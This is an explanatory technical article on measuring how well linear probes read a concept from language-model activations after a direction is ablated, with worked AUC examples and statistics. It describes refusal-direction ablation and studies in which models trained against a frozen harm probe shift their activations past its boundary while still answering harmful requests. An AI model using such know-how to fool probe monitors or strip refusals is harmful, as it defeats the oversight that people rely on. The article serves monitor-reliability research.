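# ΔAUC after ablation: what removing a direction from a language model did and did not remove

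## What is compared when a probe is scored before and after an ablation?

ΔAUC after ablation is the difference in how well a simple classifier can detect a concept inside a language model before and after researchers delete part of the model's internal signal. It is mostly of interest when the deletion also changes what the model does, for example by stopping it from refusing certain requests. Researchers then want to know whether the model lost the information behind the behaviour or only the behaviour. The comparison has no settled name. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, runs it as a routine check on ablation experiments, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) uses "residual decodability" for what a classifier can still detect afterwards.

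Grammatical number is a harmless example. An English verb agrees with its subject, so "the boy that holds the keys" takes "goes", even though the plural "keys" is closer to the verb. To test a language model on this, researchers hide the verb and compare the probabilities the model assigns to "goes" and "go". Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues chose this task in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) because a model cannot solve it without information about the subject's number. The concept also has only two values, the labels are uncontroversial, and one comparison measures the behaviour. The task suits models of very different sizes. The agreement ablations in *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) cover six models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Qwen2.5 (32 billion).

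### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position, every layer computes a vector of numbers called an activation. BERT, the model that Lasri and colleagues studied, has 12 layers, and each activation has 768 numbers.

In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer adds to the vector it receives and does not replace it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the activation at layer ℓ as

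h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the vector with which the token enters the model. Attn is the output of a layer's attention heads, which move information between token positions, and MLP is the output of its feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. This running sum is called the residual stream. Because each layer adds to it, a later layer can add back a component that a researcher deletes at layer 10.

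A direction is a unit vector r in the same space as the activations. The dot product h·r gives the amount of an activation h that lies along r. Some concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao, 2023) found that BERT's verb conjugation relies on a linear encoding of subject number. This encoding is at the subject's position in the first layer, spread over several positions in the middle layers, and at the verb's position in the last layer. A claim about "the number direction" therefore needs to specify a site, which consists of the layer, the token position and, if a researcher combines several tokens, the rule for pooling them.

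A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and adds a constant, score = θ·h + b. Training adjusts θ and b on labelled examples until plural words tend to score higher than singular ones. Lasri and colleagues fitted such probes throughout BERT and found that the activations of nouns and visible verbs removed nearly all uncertainty about grammatical number at every layer. At the position of a hidden verb, the probe could recover no information about number from the initial word vector, which is the same for every hidden word, but could recover nearly all of it from the middle layers. By then the information had reached the position where the model has to choose a verb form.

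### AUC on six examples

Suppose a probe gives three plural nouns the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three singular nouns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The AUC is the fraction of the nine plural-singular pairs in which the plural noun scores higher. The plural nouns at 0.9 and 0.7 score higher than all three singular nouns, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than all but the one at 0.6. That makes eight pairs out of nine, so the AUC is 0.89.

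AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. AUC stands for "area under the curve", and the curve is the receiver operating characteristic, which plots correct detections against false alarms as the cut-off moves. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) gives a short proof that this area equals the ranking probability.

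Accuracy, the more familiar measure, depends on a cut-off. With the same scores, the probe above gets four of six nouns right at a cut-off of 0.5 and five at 0.35. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, prefer AUC because no single cut-off is comparable between different kinds of probe, or between familiar and unfamiliar data. The same reasoning applies to ablation, which can shift all the scores at once. If all six scores fell by 0.5, a cut-off of 0.5 would label every noun singular and accuracy would drop to three of six, but the ranking, and therefore the AUC, would not change.

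*Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) points out that AUC compresses a whole curve into one number. That number does not show which cut-off to use, and two classifiers with equal AUC can perform quite differently at the cut-off that matters in practice.

Now suppose that after an ablation the plural nouns score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 and the singular ones 0.6, 0.45 and 0.2. The plural noun scores higher in six of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. ΔAUC is the later value minus the earlier one, here 0.67 − 0.89 = −0.22, and a negative value means a loss of readability. (Six examples are far too few for real work, since a single reversed pair moves the AUC by 0.11.) The later scores may come from the old probe, applied unchanged (the frozen probe), or from a new one trained on the ablated activations (the refitted probe). The two can give very different values of ΔAUC.

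### What the deletion does to a vector

Ablation, in the sense that matters here, subtracts from each activation its component along a chosen direction:

h' = h − (h·r)r

If r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and an activation h = (2, 1), their dot product is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Two times r is (1.2, 1.6), and subtracting it from h leaves h' = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of h' with r is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so h' has no component along r.

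A second activation, (1, 3), has a dot product of 3 with r. Subtracting (1.8, 2.4) leaves (−0.8, 0.6). Before the ablation, the two activations had components of 2 and 3 along r. Afterward both components are 0, so any part of the model that uses only this component gets the same input from each.

But the two vectors still differ after the ablation. They point in opposite directions, and a probe with the weights (0.8, −0.6) gives the first a score of 1 and the second a score of −1, as it would have before the ablation. If the first word is singular and the second plural, the ablation removed the information about number along r, but a probe can still read number perfectly along another direction. The ablation leaves only one dimension in this two-dimensional example, compared with 767 in BERT.

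### Readable, and relied upon

ΔAUC separates two questions that are easy to confuse: whether a probe can read the concept from the activations, and whether the model's behaviour depends on the direction the researcher deleted. The first concerns the concept encoding, which is whatever in the activations lets a probe tell whether the concept is present. The second concerns a behavioural direction, which is one whose removal or addition changes what the model does.

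Jiang gives a minimal example in which the answers differ. Let an activation hold the same yes-or-no fact y twice, h = (y, y), and let the probe use the first copy. Ablating that coordinate leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a refitted one recovers y from the second copy without loss. The behaviour collapses if the rest of the model uses the first copy and is unchanged if it uses the second, and the probe cannot show which copy the model uses.

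Lasri and colleagues draw a related distinction between a functional encoding, which the model uses for its predictions, and a spurious one, from which a probe can extract the property although the model may never use it. Real models seem to contain both. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) found the features that mark plural nouns in Pythia-70m, a model with about 70 million parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite each activation as a short list of features. Some of the features that marked plural nouns had no effect on the verb, but a probe for number can still use them.

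Some of the other features had large effects. In sentences like "The men that the dog sees", the researchers set one plural feature to its value in the matching singular sentence. For the strongest feature, this moved the model's preference between verb forms 64 percent of the way from plural to singular. The reverse edit, from singular to plural, moved it only 21 percent of the way. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the default. If they are right, deleting a plural feature could severely disrupt agreement with plural subjects but barely affect it with singular ones, so the apparent effect on behaviour would depend on the mix of singular and plural subjects in the test sentences.

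In the same study, by contrast, one feature strongly raised the probability of plural verbs whenever the researchers set it by hand, but the model did not ordinarily use that feature to carry the subject's number across a relative clause of this type. Changing a direction can therefore change the model's behaviour even if the model does not normally use that direction to convey the concept, so a successful intervention is weaker evidence of normal use than it seems.

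Outside grammar, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar split for a probe that separates true statements from false ones. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model's own answer flipped that answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many features were ablated. Ablating an equally large set that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 percent, and ablating random features flipped 1 percent. The probe's readout, however, shifted more when the probe-only features were ablated (0.24 in relative terms) than when the shared ones were (0.05). Ablating the probe-only features still flipped well more answers than ablating random ones, so whether only the probe uses a feature is a matter of degree.

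### Why the behaviour score is not enough

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) projected eight directions out of a language model's hidden state. This removed at most 1 percent of the state's length, but accuracy on subject–verb agreement fell from 0.781 to 0.500, the level expected from guessing between two verb forms. The hidden state may no longer contain the subject's number, or it may still contain it in a form that the model's output layer cannot use. Agreement accuracy would be 0.500 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish between them.

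An ablation can cause errors by removing information or by stopping the model from using it. In Pythia-1b, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) traces subject-verb agreement through ten neurons at the subject's position, one attention head in layer 13 that moves the number feature to the position of the prediction, and a few neurons in layer 14 that promote or suppress particular verb forms. If the circuit is complete, disabling the attention head would stop number from reaching the position where the model picks the verb. If the layer-14 neurons were disabled instead, number would still arrive, but the model would fail to act on it. The model might produce the same wrong verbs in both cases, and more agreement tests would not distinguish them. A probe for number at the position of the prediction would, because its score should fall to chance in the first case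 and stay high in the second.

### The four outcomes

Probing and ablation were both in use before they were combined in this comparison. Work with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019, according to Barez and colleagues, and identified many properties that a classifier could extract from activations. A probe score on its own could not show that a model used any of these properties, so researchers began using probes to intervene on models. Giulianelli and colleagues altered a model's behaviour with a trained probe in 2018, and in 2020 Ravfogel and colleagues introduced a method that fits a probe, projects out its direction and repeats until no linear probe succeeds. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed a property from the activations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. It used the second probe score to confirm that the removal had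 worked and treated the change in behaviour as the finding, whereas ΔAUC after ablation treats the probe scores from before and after the ablation as findings.

After an ablation, task performance and the probe's score can each fall or hold up, which gives four possible outcomes. Published experiments come close to covering all four, though most report accuracy or a related measure instead of AUC. Lasri and colleagues found that BERT got worse at agreement as grammatical number became harder to read from it. Elazar and colleagues removed phrase boundaries from BERT's activations, and word prediction did not suffer. Jiang trained small models to track how deeply brackets nest. Deleting the probe's direction reduced task accuracy by close to a third, but a refitted probe scored as well as before. On parity, where the model tracks whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, Jiang found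 that both task performance and the refitted probe's score held up.

In the table, AUC is the score of a refitted probe. The third column shows what each outcome seems to mean at first, and all four interpretations still need to be tested.

| Behaviour | AUC after ablation | First reading, to be tested | A case close to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Fell | The ablation removed the concept, and the behaviour depended on it | Number agreement in BERT (Lasri and colleagues) |
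| Changed | Stayed high | The model still represents the concept but no longer acts on it | Bracket depth (Jiang) |
| Unchanged | Fell | The model does not need the concept for this behaviour | Phrase boundaries in BERT (Elazar and colleagues) |
| Unchanged | Stayed high | Neither the concept nor the behaviour depends on the deleted direction | Parity (Jiang) |

Each of these readings has an alternative that fits the same two numbers. When behaviour and AUC both fall, the ablation may simply have damaged the activations. A random control, which ablates an equal number of random directions, can test for this. When AUC falls but behaviour holds, Barez and colleagues warn that a redundant copy or another pathway may be supplying the information. When neither changes, the deleted direction may have carried very little of the activations' variation. Jiang found this in one pretrained model, where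 the probe's direction held no more variation than a random one. When the behaviour disappears but AUC stays high, the probe may be reading a copy of the concept that the model never used, like the second y in (y, y). The high score then shows that the concept can still be read from the activations, but it is no evidence that the model has kept the information in a form it can use.

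## How is ΔAUC calculated, and what can a small value hide?

To place an experiment in one of those four rows, researchers need five numbers: the behaviour score before and after the ablation, the probe's AUC before it, and the AUCs of the frozen probe and a refitted probe after it. Each of the two later AUCs gives its own ΔAUC. Some choices researchers make before the ablation can push ΔAUC toward zero, and so can a probe that starts with too high an AUC.

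### The steps in order

Researchers first split the labelled examples into three parts: one for fitting probes, one for choosing settings such as the layer, and one for the final scores. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) trained probes to separate harmful prompts from benign ones in 12 small language models. The study used 100 prompts of each kind for fitting, 50 of each for choosing the layer, and 1,420 for evaluation, 550 of which came from three collections not used for fitting.

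A clean split does not help if the classes differ in something trivial. In the two collections behind the fitting data, every harmful prompt ended in a punctuation mark and almost no benign prompt did. A classifier using only this difference reached an AUC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer stripped the punctuation. If it had stayed, a probe could have scored almost perfectly by detecting it, both before and after the deletion of a direction related to harm, and ΔAUC would have been close to zero for a reason unrelated to harm. *harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, a post that follows harm probes through the training of the language model OLMo, reports a very high AUC even near initialization, when the model had learned almost nothing. The main suspected cause is the post's own test data.

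The next step is to fit the first probe at a chosen site and record its AUC on the evaluation examples. The direction to ablate should also come only from the fitting examples. Researchers should choose the layer using a separate set of examples, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually an overestimate. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) measured how well a probe can read which task a prompt has assigned to which name, and they excluded an older set of results in which the best layer had been chosen by test accuracy. The layer should also be fixed before the ablation, because researchers who pick the best layer once before it and again after it may be comparing two different sites.

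Researchers can then ablate the direction in two ways. Llorente-Saguer saved the activations to disk and subtracted the component from the saved copies. This is enough for probe scores at that site, but the model never runs on the altered activations, so it produces no new behaviour to measure. To get a behaviour score, researchers have to delete the component while the model is running. This also changes what the later layers compute, so a probe at a later layer measures the combined effect of the deletion and those changes.

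For the frozen score, researchers apply the first probe and its preprocessing, both unchanged, to the ablated evaluation examples. Bajwa and Poesio, for example, rescale activations to zero mean and unit variance before fitting some of their probes, and they apply the same rescaling to new examples. Recalculating the mean after an ablation would refit part of the probe.

For the refitted score, researchers ablate the fitting examples as well, train a new probe on them, and score it on the ablated evaluation examples. The new probe should be fitted the same way as the first, with the same number of examples and the same regularisation (the penalty on large weights). Otherwise ΔAUC also includes any difference in how well the two probes were fitted.

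Finally, researchers run the model on the evaluation inputs with and without the ablation and compare its behaviour. The inputs should be the same because the effect of an ablation can depend on their mix, for example on how many have singular or plural subjects.

### What the two later scores are for

The frozen score shows whether an existing detector still works. A company that uses a probe to flag harmful requests would want to check this after any change to its model. The refitted score shows whether a new probe trained on the altered activations can still find the concept, so it is the better test of whether the information is gone. If only the frozen score falls, as in Jiang's example of a fact stored twice, a new probe can still read the concept in some other way.

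An example with two-dimensional activations shows how far the scores can diverge. Suppose the negative examples follow a Gaussian distribution centered at (0, 0) and the positive examples follow one centered at (2, 2). Both distributions have identity covariance, so the two coordinates vary independently within each class, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best linear probe adds the two coordinates, which measures position along the line between the class means.

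Let d be the distance between the means. Along that line, the difference between a random positive example and a random negative one has a mean of d and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. The positive example scores higher whenever this difference is above zero, so

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. With d = √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83, the AUC is Φ(2) ≈ 0.977.

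Deleting the first coordinate changes the means to (0, 0) and (0, 2). The distance between them shrinks to 2, so a refitted probe has an AUC of Φ(1.41) ≈ 0.921. Before the ablation, a probe that reads only one coordinate also has d = 2 and an AUC of 0.921. After it, a probe that reads only the first coordinate gives every example the same score, so its AUC drops to 0.5, while the AUC of a probe that reads only the second stays at 0.921.

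| Probe | AUC before | AUC after | ΔAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to both coordinates, then refitted | 0.977 | 0.921 | −0.056 |
| Frozen, reads the first coordinate | 0.921 | 0.5 | −0.421 |
| Frozen, reads the second coordinate | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0 |

All three values of ΔAUC are correct for the same ablation and dataset. A researcher who used only the probe on the first coordinate could claim that the ablation completely removed the concept, but using only the probe on the second could lead to the claim that it left the concept intact.

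A frozen probe that adds both coordinates would do as well as the refitted one here, since its score after the deletion is the second coordinate. But this depends on the two coordinates varying independently. Suppose instead that they have a correlation of 0.8 and that the class means differ by (2, 1). The second coordinate now contains much of the same noise as the first and less of the signal, so the best probe subtracts it, with weights in the ratio 2 to −1 and an AUC of 0.943. Deleting the first coordinate leaves only the negative weight with any effect, so the frozen probe ranks the examples backwards, with an AUC of 0.240. A refitted probe reverses the sign and gets 0.760. ΔAUC is −0.703 for the frozen probe and −0.183 for the refitted one.

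An AUC well below 0.5 therefore suggests that the concept is still readable. Reporting the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC can hide this. Llorente-Saguer calls this convention "effective AUROC" and needs it for directions found without labels. In the example, it would turn 0.240 into 0.760. Reversals also happen in real models. In one experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, researchers fitted truth probes on a task in which the prompt stated the relevant fact, then applied them without refitting to a task in which the model had to infer the fact. The AUC fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on the new task reached 1.000 by layer 24.

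### Refitting has problems of its own

Refitting a probe can change its score even when the concept encoding has hardly changed, so the refitted score is not always the one to trust. *The Truth Was Never Gone* shows this with 15 versions of an instruction to the model. The researchers fitted truth probes on trials that involved an ally and scored them on trials that involved a rival. When they took the direction from one reference version and applied it, frozen, to the other 14, it scored between 0.875 and 1.000. When they refitted the probe for each version, the scores varied far more. For one version, both probes classified the ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials the frozen probe had an AUC of 0.986 and the refitted probe had an AUC of 0.080.

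The researchers also compared pairs of versions under which the model deceived about equally often. The median difference within a pair was 0.335 for the refitted AUCs and 0.025 for the frozen ones. None of this involved an ablation, and the rival trials were a harder test than a held-out sample of the ally trials would have been. Still, someone comparing versions using only refitted probes could easily have mistaken differences between fits for differences between versions.

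In an ablation experiment, a simple piece of algebra gives a way to notice such trouble. Let θ be the weights of any linear probe on the ablated activations. Its score is

θ·h' = θ·h − (h·r)(θ·r) = [θ − (θ·r)r]·h

The expression in square brackets is a set of weights for the original activations. Any linear probe that works after the ablation therefore has an equivalent that works just as well before it, and the best possible AUC cannot rise. (This holds when researchers probe the same vectors that they ablate. It does not hold at later layers of a running model, where nonlinear steps come in between.)

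Measured AUC sometimes rises after ablation. When Llorente-Saguer removed a direction associated with refusal from the saved activations of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and refitted the harm probe, its AUC rose from 0.929 to 0.949. The ablation cannot have added linearly readable information, so the first probe must not have been the best possible linear probe. This is not very surprising with 200 fitting examples and 896 numbers per activation. But if the choice of fit alone can move the AUC by 0.02 in this setting, a loss of 0.02 might also come from the fit. Repeating the whole procedure with different fitting samples would show how much of ΔAUC is due to the fit.

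### A frozen probe can fail while the concept stays readable

The clearest demonstration comes from experiments that changed the model by training rather than ablation. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), started with chat models that did not refuse harmful requests, either because directional ablation had removed their refusals or because they never had any. Training then lowered a harm probe's score on the models' own answers, while a penalty kept their behaviour on ordinary requests close to the original. The researchers hoped that a model would stop giving harmful answers once its activations no longer scored as harmful on the probe.

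This did not work with a frozen probe. The models still gave largely harmful answers, but their activations had moved to the other side of the probe's decision boundary, and harm was still linearly encoded in them. When the researchers kept updating the probe during training, harmful compliance fell substantially.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses nearly the same design and gives details for Mistral 7B Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusals removed. The probe penalty for a token with score z is max(0, 1 + z), for answers to both harmful and benign prompts, so it reaches zero once every token scores −1 or lower. An easy way to achieve this is to shift all activations by the same amount in one direction, which is roughly what happened. The average scores of harmful and benign answers both fell, the harmful ones crossed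 the boundary, and the penalty went to zero. The models' scores on StrongREJECT, which measures how far a model complies with harmful requests, stayed above 0.40.

A new linear probe could still separate the two classes after the models were trained against a single frozen linear probe. The new probe's AUC was 0.88 for Mistral and 0.90 for Llama, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. Each figure is the maximum over layers, so by itself it does not show what happened at layer 19, where the frozen probe was applied. But the study also refitted a probe at every layer and training step and found high scores almost everywhere.

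As the example with six nouns showed, an equal shift in all scores can change accuracy but not AUC. Training causes such a shift if it adds the same vector c to every activation, because the new score is then

θ·(h + c) + b = (θ·h + b) + θ·c

The last term, θ·c, is the same for every example.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, found a similar result in six language models after further training. A frozen harm probe kept an AUC of 0.750 to 0.995 in 72 test cases, but its accuracy at the old cut-off was 0.60 or lower in 49 of them.

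Ablation also leaves cut-offs in the wrong place. In the first two-coordinate example, the probe that adds both coordinates is right 92 percent of the time with a cut-off at 2. After the first coordinate is deleted, the frozen probe is right only 74 percent of the time with the old cut-off, but 84 percent with a cut-off at 1. More than half of the apparent loss therefore came from the cut-off, not from the concept becoming less readable. For someone who runs the probe as an alarm, though, a frozen AUC of 0.921 is little help if the alarm no longer goes off.

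### Small changes near the ceiling

AUC cannot exceed 1, and for well-separated classes it changes very slowly. Turning the earlier formula around gives the distance between the classes that corresponds to a given score:

d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC)

An AUC of 0.999 corresponds to a distance d of about 4.37 standard deviations between the class means, and an AUC of 0.990 to about 3.29. A fall from 0.999 to 0.990 is a ΔAUC of only −0.009, but it removes about a quarter of the separation. The same fall from 0.750 to 0.741 would remove only about 4 percent. This matters for much of the literature because harm probes usually start near the top of the scale. The conversion assumes Gaussian scores with equal variance in both classes, which real probes satisfy only roughly, so d approximates the size of a change.

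The practical effect of the lost separation depends on how many false alarms are tolerable. A monitor that reads every request to a popular chatbot is useful only if it flags a tiny share of the harmless ones. For such cases, researchers often report the true-positive rate at a 1 percent false-positive rate. They set the cut-off so that 1 percent of benign examples exceed it, then measure the share of harmful examples that also exceed it. In the Gaussian example, this cut-off lies 2.33 standard deviations above the benign mean, and the probe catches a share Φ(d − 2.33) of the harmful examples. That share falls from 98 percent at an AUC of 0.999 to 83 percent at 0.990, so the share of missed examples rises roughly eightfold, from 2 to 17 percent.

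Llorente-Saguer found large differences of this kind between ways of fitting a harm probe to the same activations. Averaged over the 12 models, all three supervised methods had an AUC above 0.96:

| Method | Mean AUC | Mean true-positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Direction optimised for AUC | 0.982 | 0.797 |
| Difference between class means | 0.975 | 0.706 |
| Angle to a fitted direction | 0.962 | 0.607 |

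AUC differed by 0.020 between the best and worst methods, while the true-positive rate differed by 0.190. The contrast was larger for a frozen probe in the same study, which applied a harm direction from the base version of Gemma-3 to the instruction-tuned version. Its AUC was 0.922, compared with 0.979 for the tuned model's own direction, but its true-positive rate was only 0.175, compared with 0.751.

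The true-positive rate at a 1 percent false-positive rate can't be determined from AUC alone, because AUC depends on the whole ranking, whereas the 1 percent cut-off depends only on the few benign examples with the highest scores. ShieldGemma, a safety classifier with 9 billion parameters that Llorente-Saguer tested for comparison, had an AUC of 0.939. The Gaussian formula gives a true-positive rate of about 0.44 for that AUC, but the measured rate was 0.304. The shortfall came mostly from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. With ordinary instructions as the benign examples, ShieldGemma caught 80 to 95 percent of harmful prompts, depending on their source. With XSTest, it caught 15 to 31 percent. An ablation study that uses only easy benign prompts could miss a similar weakness both before and after the ablation.

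The true-positive rate at a 1 percent false-positive rate is noisy. With the 750 benign evaluation prompts in this study, 1 percent is only seven or eight prompts, so a few unusual ones can move the cut-off a long way. For one version of Qwen2.5, the 95 percent interval ran from 0.975 to 0.986 for the AUC and from 0.455 to 0.840 for the true-positive rate. Reporting both measures makes sense, but the true-positive rate needs far more benign examples than most studies have.

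### Intervals and the meaning of "no significant drop"

Even with the probes held fixed, a different set of evaluation examples would give a slightly different ΔAUC. Researchers usually estimate this variation with a bootstrap. They draw examples at random from the evaluation set, with replacement, sampling positives and negatives separately so that each class keeps its original size. In a paired bootstrap, they calculate the AUC before and after ablation on the same draw and take the difference. They repeat this a thousand times or more, and the middle 95 percent of the differences give the interval for ΔAUC.

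Pairing matters because an example that is hard for the probe before the ablation tends to be hard afterward. A sample with many hard examples lowers both AUCs, and subtracting one from the other removes most of this shared variation. Suppose each AUC has a standard error of 0.010 and their correlation is 0.9. The standard error of their difference is then √(2 × 0.010² × (1 − 0.9)) ≈ 0.0045. Treating the AUCs as independent would give 0.014, about three times as large, and a real loss of 0.015 would be hard to distinguish from noise.

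Llorente-Saguer reports a separate interval for each AUC and describes several of the changes after ablation as "within bootstrap noise". This seems right for most of the models. In one comparison on Gemma-3-1B, however, the AUC fell from 0.991 (interval 0.988 to 0.994) to 0.981 (interval 0.976 to 0.986). These intervals do not overlap, so a paired interval for the change would very probably have excluded zero. Measured by d, the separation fell by about 12 percent.

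That fall could still be an accident of refitting, because a bootstrap over evaluation examples keeps both probes fixed. Ravulapalli and Chadha acknowledge this limit in their own intervals, which come from resampling test examples and do not cover other training seeds or prompt wordings. To include the variation from fitting, researchers would have to redraw the fitting examples and retrain both probes each time. This takes little compute for linear probes on saved activations, so there is little reason to leave it out.

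"No significant drop" means only that the interval for ΔAUC includes zero, which is more likely when the interval is wide. It does not by itself show that an ablation left a concept readable. A study with 30 test examples will find no significant drop after almost any moderate damage. Ravulapalli and Chadha got a similarly inconclusive result when they compared two decoders on 193 examples that a Pythia model had answered wrongly. One decoder used the model's final activations and the other used its output scores. The difference in log loss, a measure of how well a decoder's probabilities fit the labels, was −0.007, with an interval from −0.179 to 0.162. They conclude that they did not detect an advantage for the activations, and do not claim that the two are equally informative.

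To support the stronger claim, researchers need an equivalence margin, the largest loss they would consider unimportant. They conclude that the concept is still about as readable as before only if the whole interval lies above the negative of that margin. Suppose the margin is 0.02. An interval from −0.06 to 0.01 includes zero, so the drop is not significant, but the loss could be three times the margin, so the result is inconclusive. An interval from −0.009 to −0.002 shows a statistically significant drop that is too small to matter.

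Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the results, because afterward they could pick one just wide enough to fit the interval. In the Gemma-3 comparison, even the top of the first interval and the bottom of the second are only 0.018 apart, so the change would most likely have counted as negligible with a margin of 0.02, but it would not have with a margin of 0.005. Llorente-Saguer fixed no margin, so "within bootstrap noise" doesn't establish whether the change was negligible.

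A sensible margin also depends on the probe's baseline AUC. A loss of 0.01 is minor from a baseline of 0.75, but with a margin of 0.01, the fall from 0.999 to 0.990 could pass as negligible despite the eightfold rise in missed examples. For probes with an AUC near 1, a safer margin is a fraction of d or a number of additional misses at a fixed false-positive rate.

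## When does removing a direction remove the information as well?

Whether a ΔAUC of −0.02 is surprising depends on how much the deletion should have removed. For linear probes, researchers can estimate this in advance from the means and spread of the two classes.

### The difference between the class means

Let μ₁ be the mean activation of the positive examples, μ₀ the mean of the negative ones, and δ = μ₁ − μ₀ the difference. An ablation changes these means exactly as it changes a single activation, so deleting a unit direction r leaves a difference of

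δ' = δ − (δ·r)r

Ablating r leaves a difference of length |δ| sin θ between the class means, where δ is the original difference and θ is the angle between r and δ. This length is zero only when r lies along δ, so that is the only direction whose removal makes the class means equal.

In the first two-coordinate example above, the class means were (0, 0) and (2, 2), and a refitted probe still had an AUC of 0.921 after the first coordinate was deleted. Deleting the direction (0.71, 0.71) gives both classes the same mean. The classes already had the same spread, so their distributions are now identical, and no probe of any kind can have an AUC above 0.5.

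Most deletions fall between these two cases. If the classes are Gaussian with equal noise in every direction, the separation d shrinks to d√(1 − c²), where c is the cosine of the angle between r and δ. For a probe that starts at an AUC of 0.990, this gives:

| Cosine between deleted direction and mean difference | AUC of refitted probe | ΔAUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.978 | −0.012 |
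| 0.7 | 0.952 | −0.038 |
| 0.9 | 0.845 | −0.145 |
| 0.99 | 0.629 | −0.361 |
| 1 | 0.500 | −0.490 |

When two directions have a cosine of 0.9, deleting one still leaves an AUC of 0.845 for the other. If a researcher ablates a direction chosen for its effect on behaviour, a probe for a related concept should therefore keep most of its AUC, unless the two directions nearly coincide.

### Equal means and the best linear predictor

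Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that the class means are equal if and only if, for every convex loss, no linear probe has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two scores is never higher than the average of the two losses. Squared error and the logistic loss, which most probes minimise, are both convex.

One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. Because the loss is convex, any linear probe's average loss within a class is at least the loss at its average score for that class. Because the probe is linear, that average score is the score of the class's mean activation. If both classes have the same mean, they have the same average score, and a constant predictor that outputs this score for every example does at least as well as the probe.

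For the converse, we start from the best constant predictor under the logistic loss. At this predictor, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is proportional to δ. If the means differ, a small step along δ lowers the loss, so the constant is not the best linear predictor.

Belrose and colleagues call activations with this property linearly guarded. They show that multiplying each activation by a matrix and adding a constant guards a yes-or-no concept if and only if the matrix sends δ to zero. A concept with k classes has up to k − 1 independent differences between class means, and the matrix has to send all of them to zero.

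### Why deleting the probe's own direction is not enough

An obvious way to remove a concept is to fit a logistic regression, a standard linear probe, and delete the direction of its weights. This usually leaves a mean difference behind, because a good probe does not point along the mean difference. For Gaussian classes with the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how strongly the coordinates vary and correlate, the best weights are

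w = Σ⁻¹δ

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to noisy directions and lets one coordinate cancel noise in another. The weights are parallel to δ only in special cases, such as when the noise is equal in every direction.

In the second two-coordinate example, the coordinates had a correlation of 0.8, the means differed by (2, 1), and the best probe used weights in the ratio 2 to −1, with an AUC of 0.943. Deleting the probe's direction leaves only the position along (1, 2). The means still differ by 1.79 along that direction, with a standard deviation of 1.28, so a refitted probe has an AUC of 0.838. Deleting the direction of the mean difference lowers the AUC to 0.5. Even deleting the first coordinate, which left an AUC of 0.760, removed more than deleting the best probe's direction did.

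For Gaussian classes, a general formula covers all these cases:

d'² = d² − v(w·r)²

Here d and d' are the separations that the best linear probe achieves before and after the deletion, and v is the part of the variance along r that cannot be predicted from the remaining components. Deleting r greatly reduces the separation only if the probe gives r a large weight and v is not close to zero. In the example, r is the probe's own direction and has the largest possible weight, but v is only 0.22, so d² falls from 5 to 1.95.

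The fitting method also matters. A strong penalty on large weights pulls a logistic regression's direction toward the mean difference, so two researchers who both "delete the probe direction" can delete quite different directions if their penalties differ.

### Equal means do not force AUC to 0.5

The theorem concerns expected loss, but AUC depends only on ranking. Suppose an erasure leaves only one coordinate. Every negative example has the value 0, and a positive example has the value −1 with probability 0.75 and 3 with probability 0.25. The mean of the positive class is −0.75 + 0.75 = 0, so the class means are equal and, under a convex loss, no linear probe can have a lower expected loss than a constant prediction. But a positive example ranks above a negative one only a quarter of the time, so the coordinate's AUC is 0.25, or 0.75 with the sign reversed.

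A convex loss doesn't detect this because it depends on how far each score moves. Reversing the sign moves three quarters of the positive examples the right way by 1 and a quarter of them the wrong way by 3, and at best the two effects cancel. AUC depends only on how the examples are ranked, so it counts each example equally, however far off it is. The reversed score's AUC can also be higher than 0.75. If 99 percent of the positive examples were at −1 and the rest at 99, the means would still be equal, and the reversed score would have an AUC of 0.99.

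Skewed scores cause this discrepancy. When the scores of both classes are symmetric around the same mean, the AUC is 0.5.

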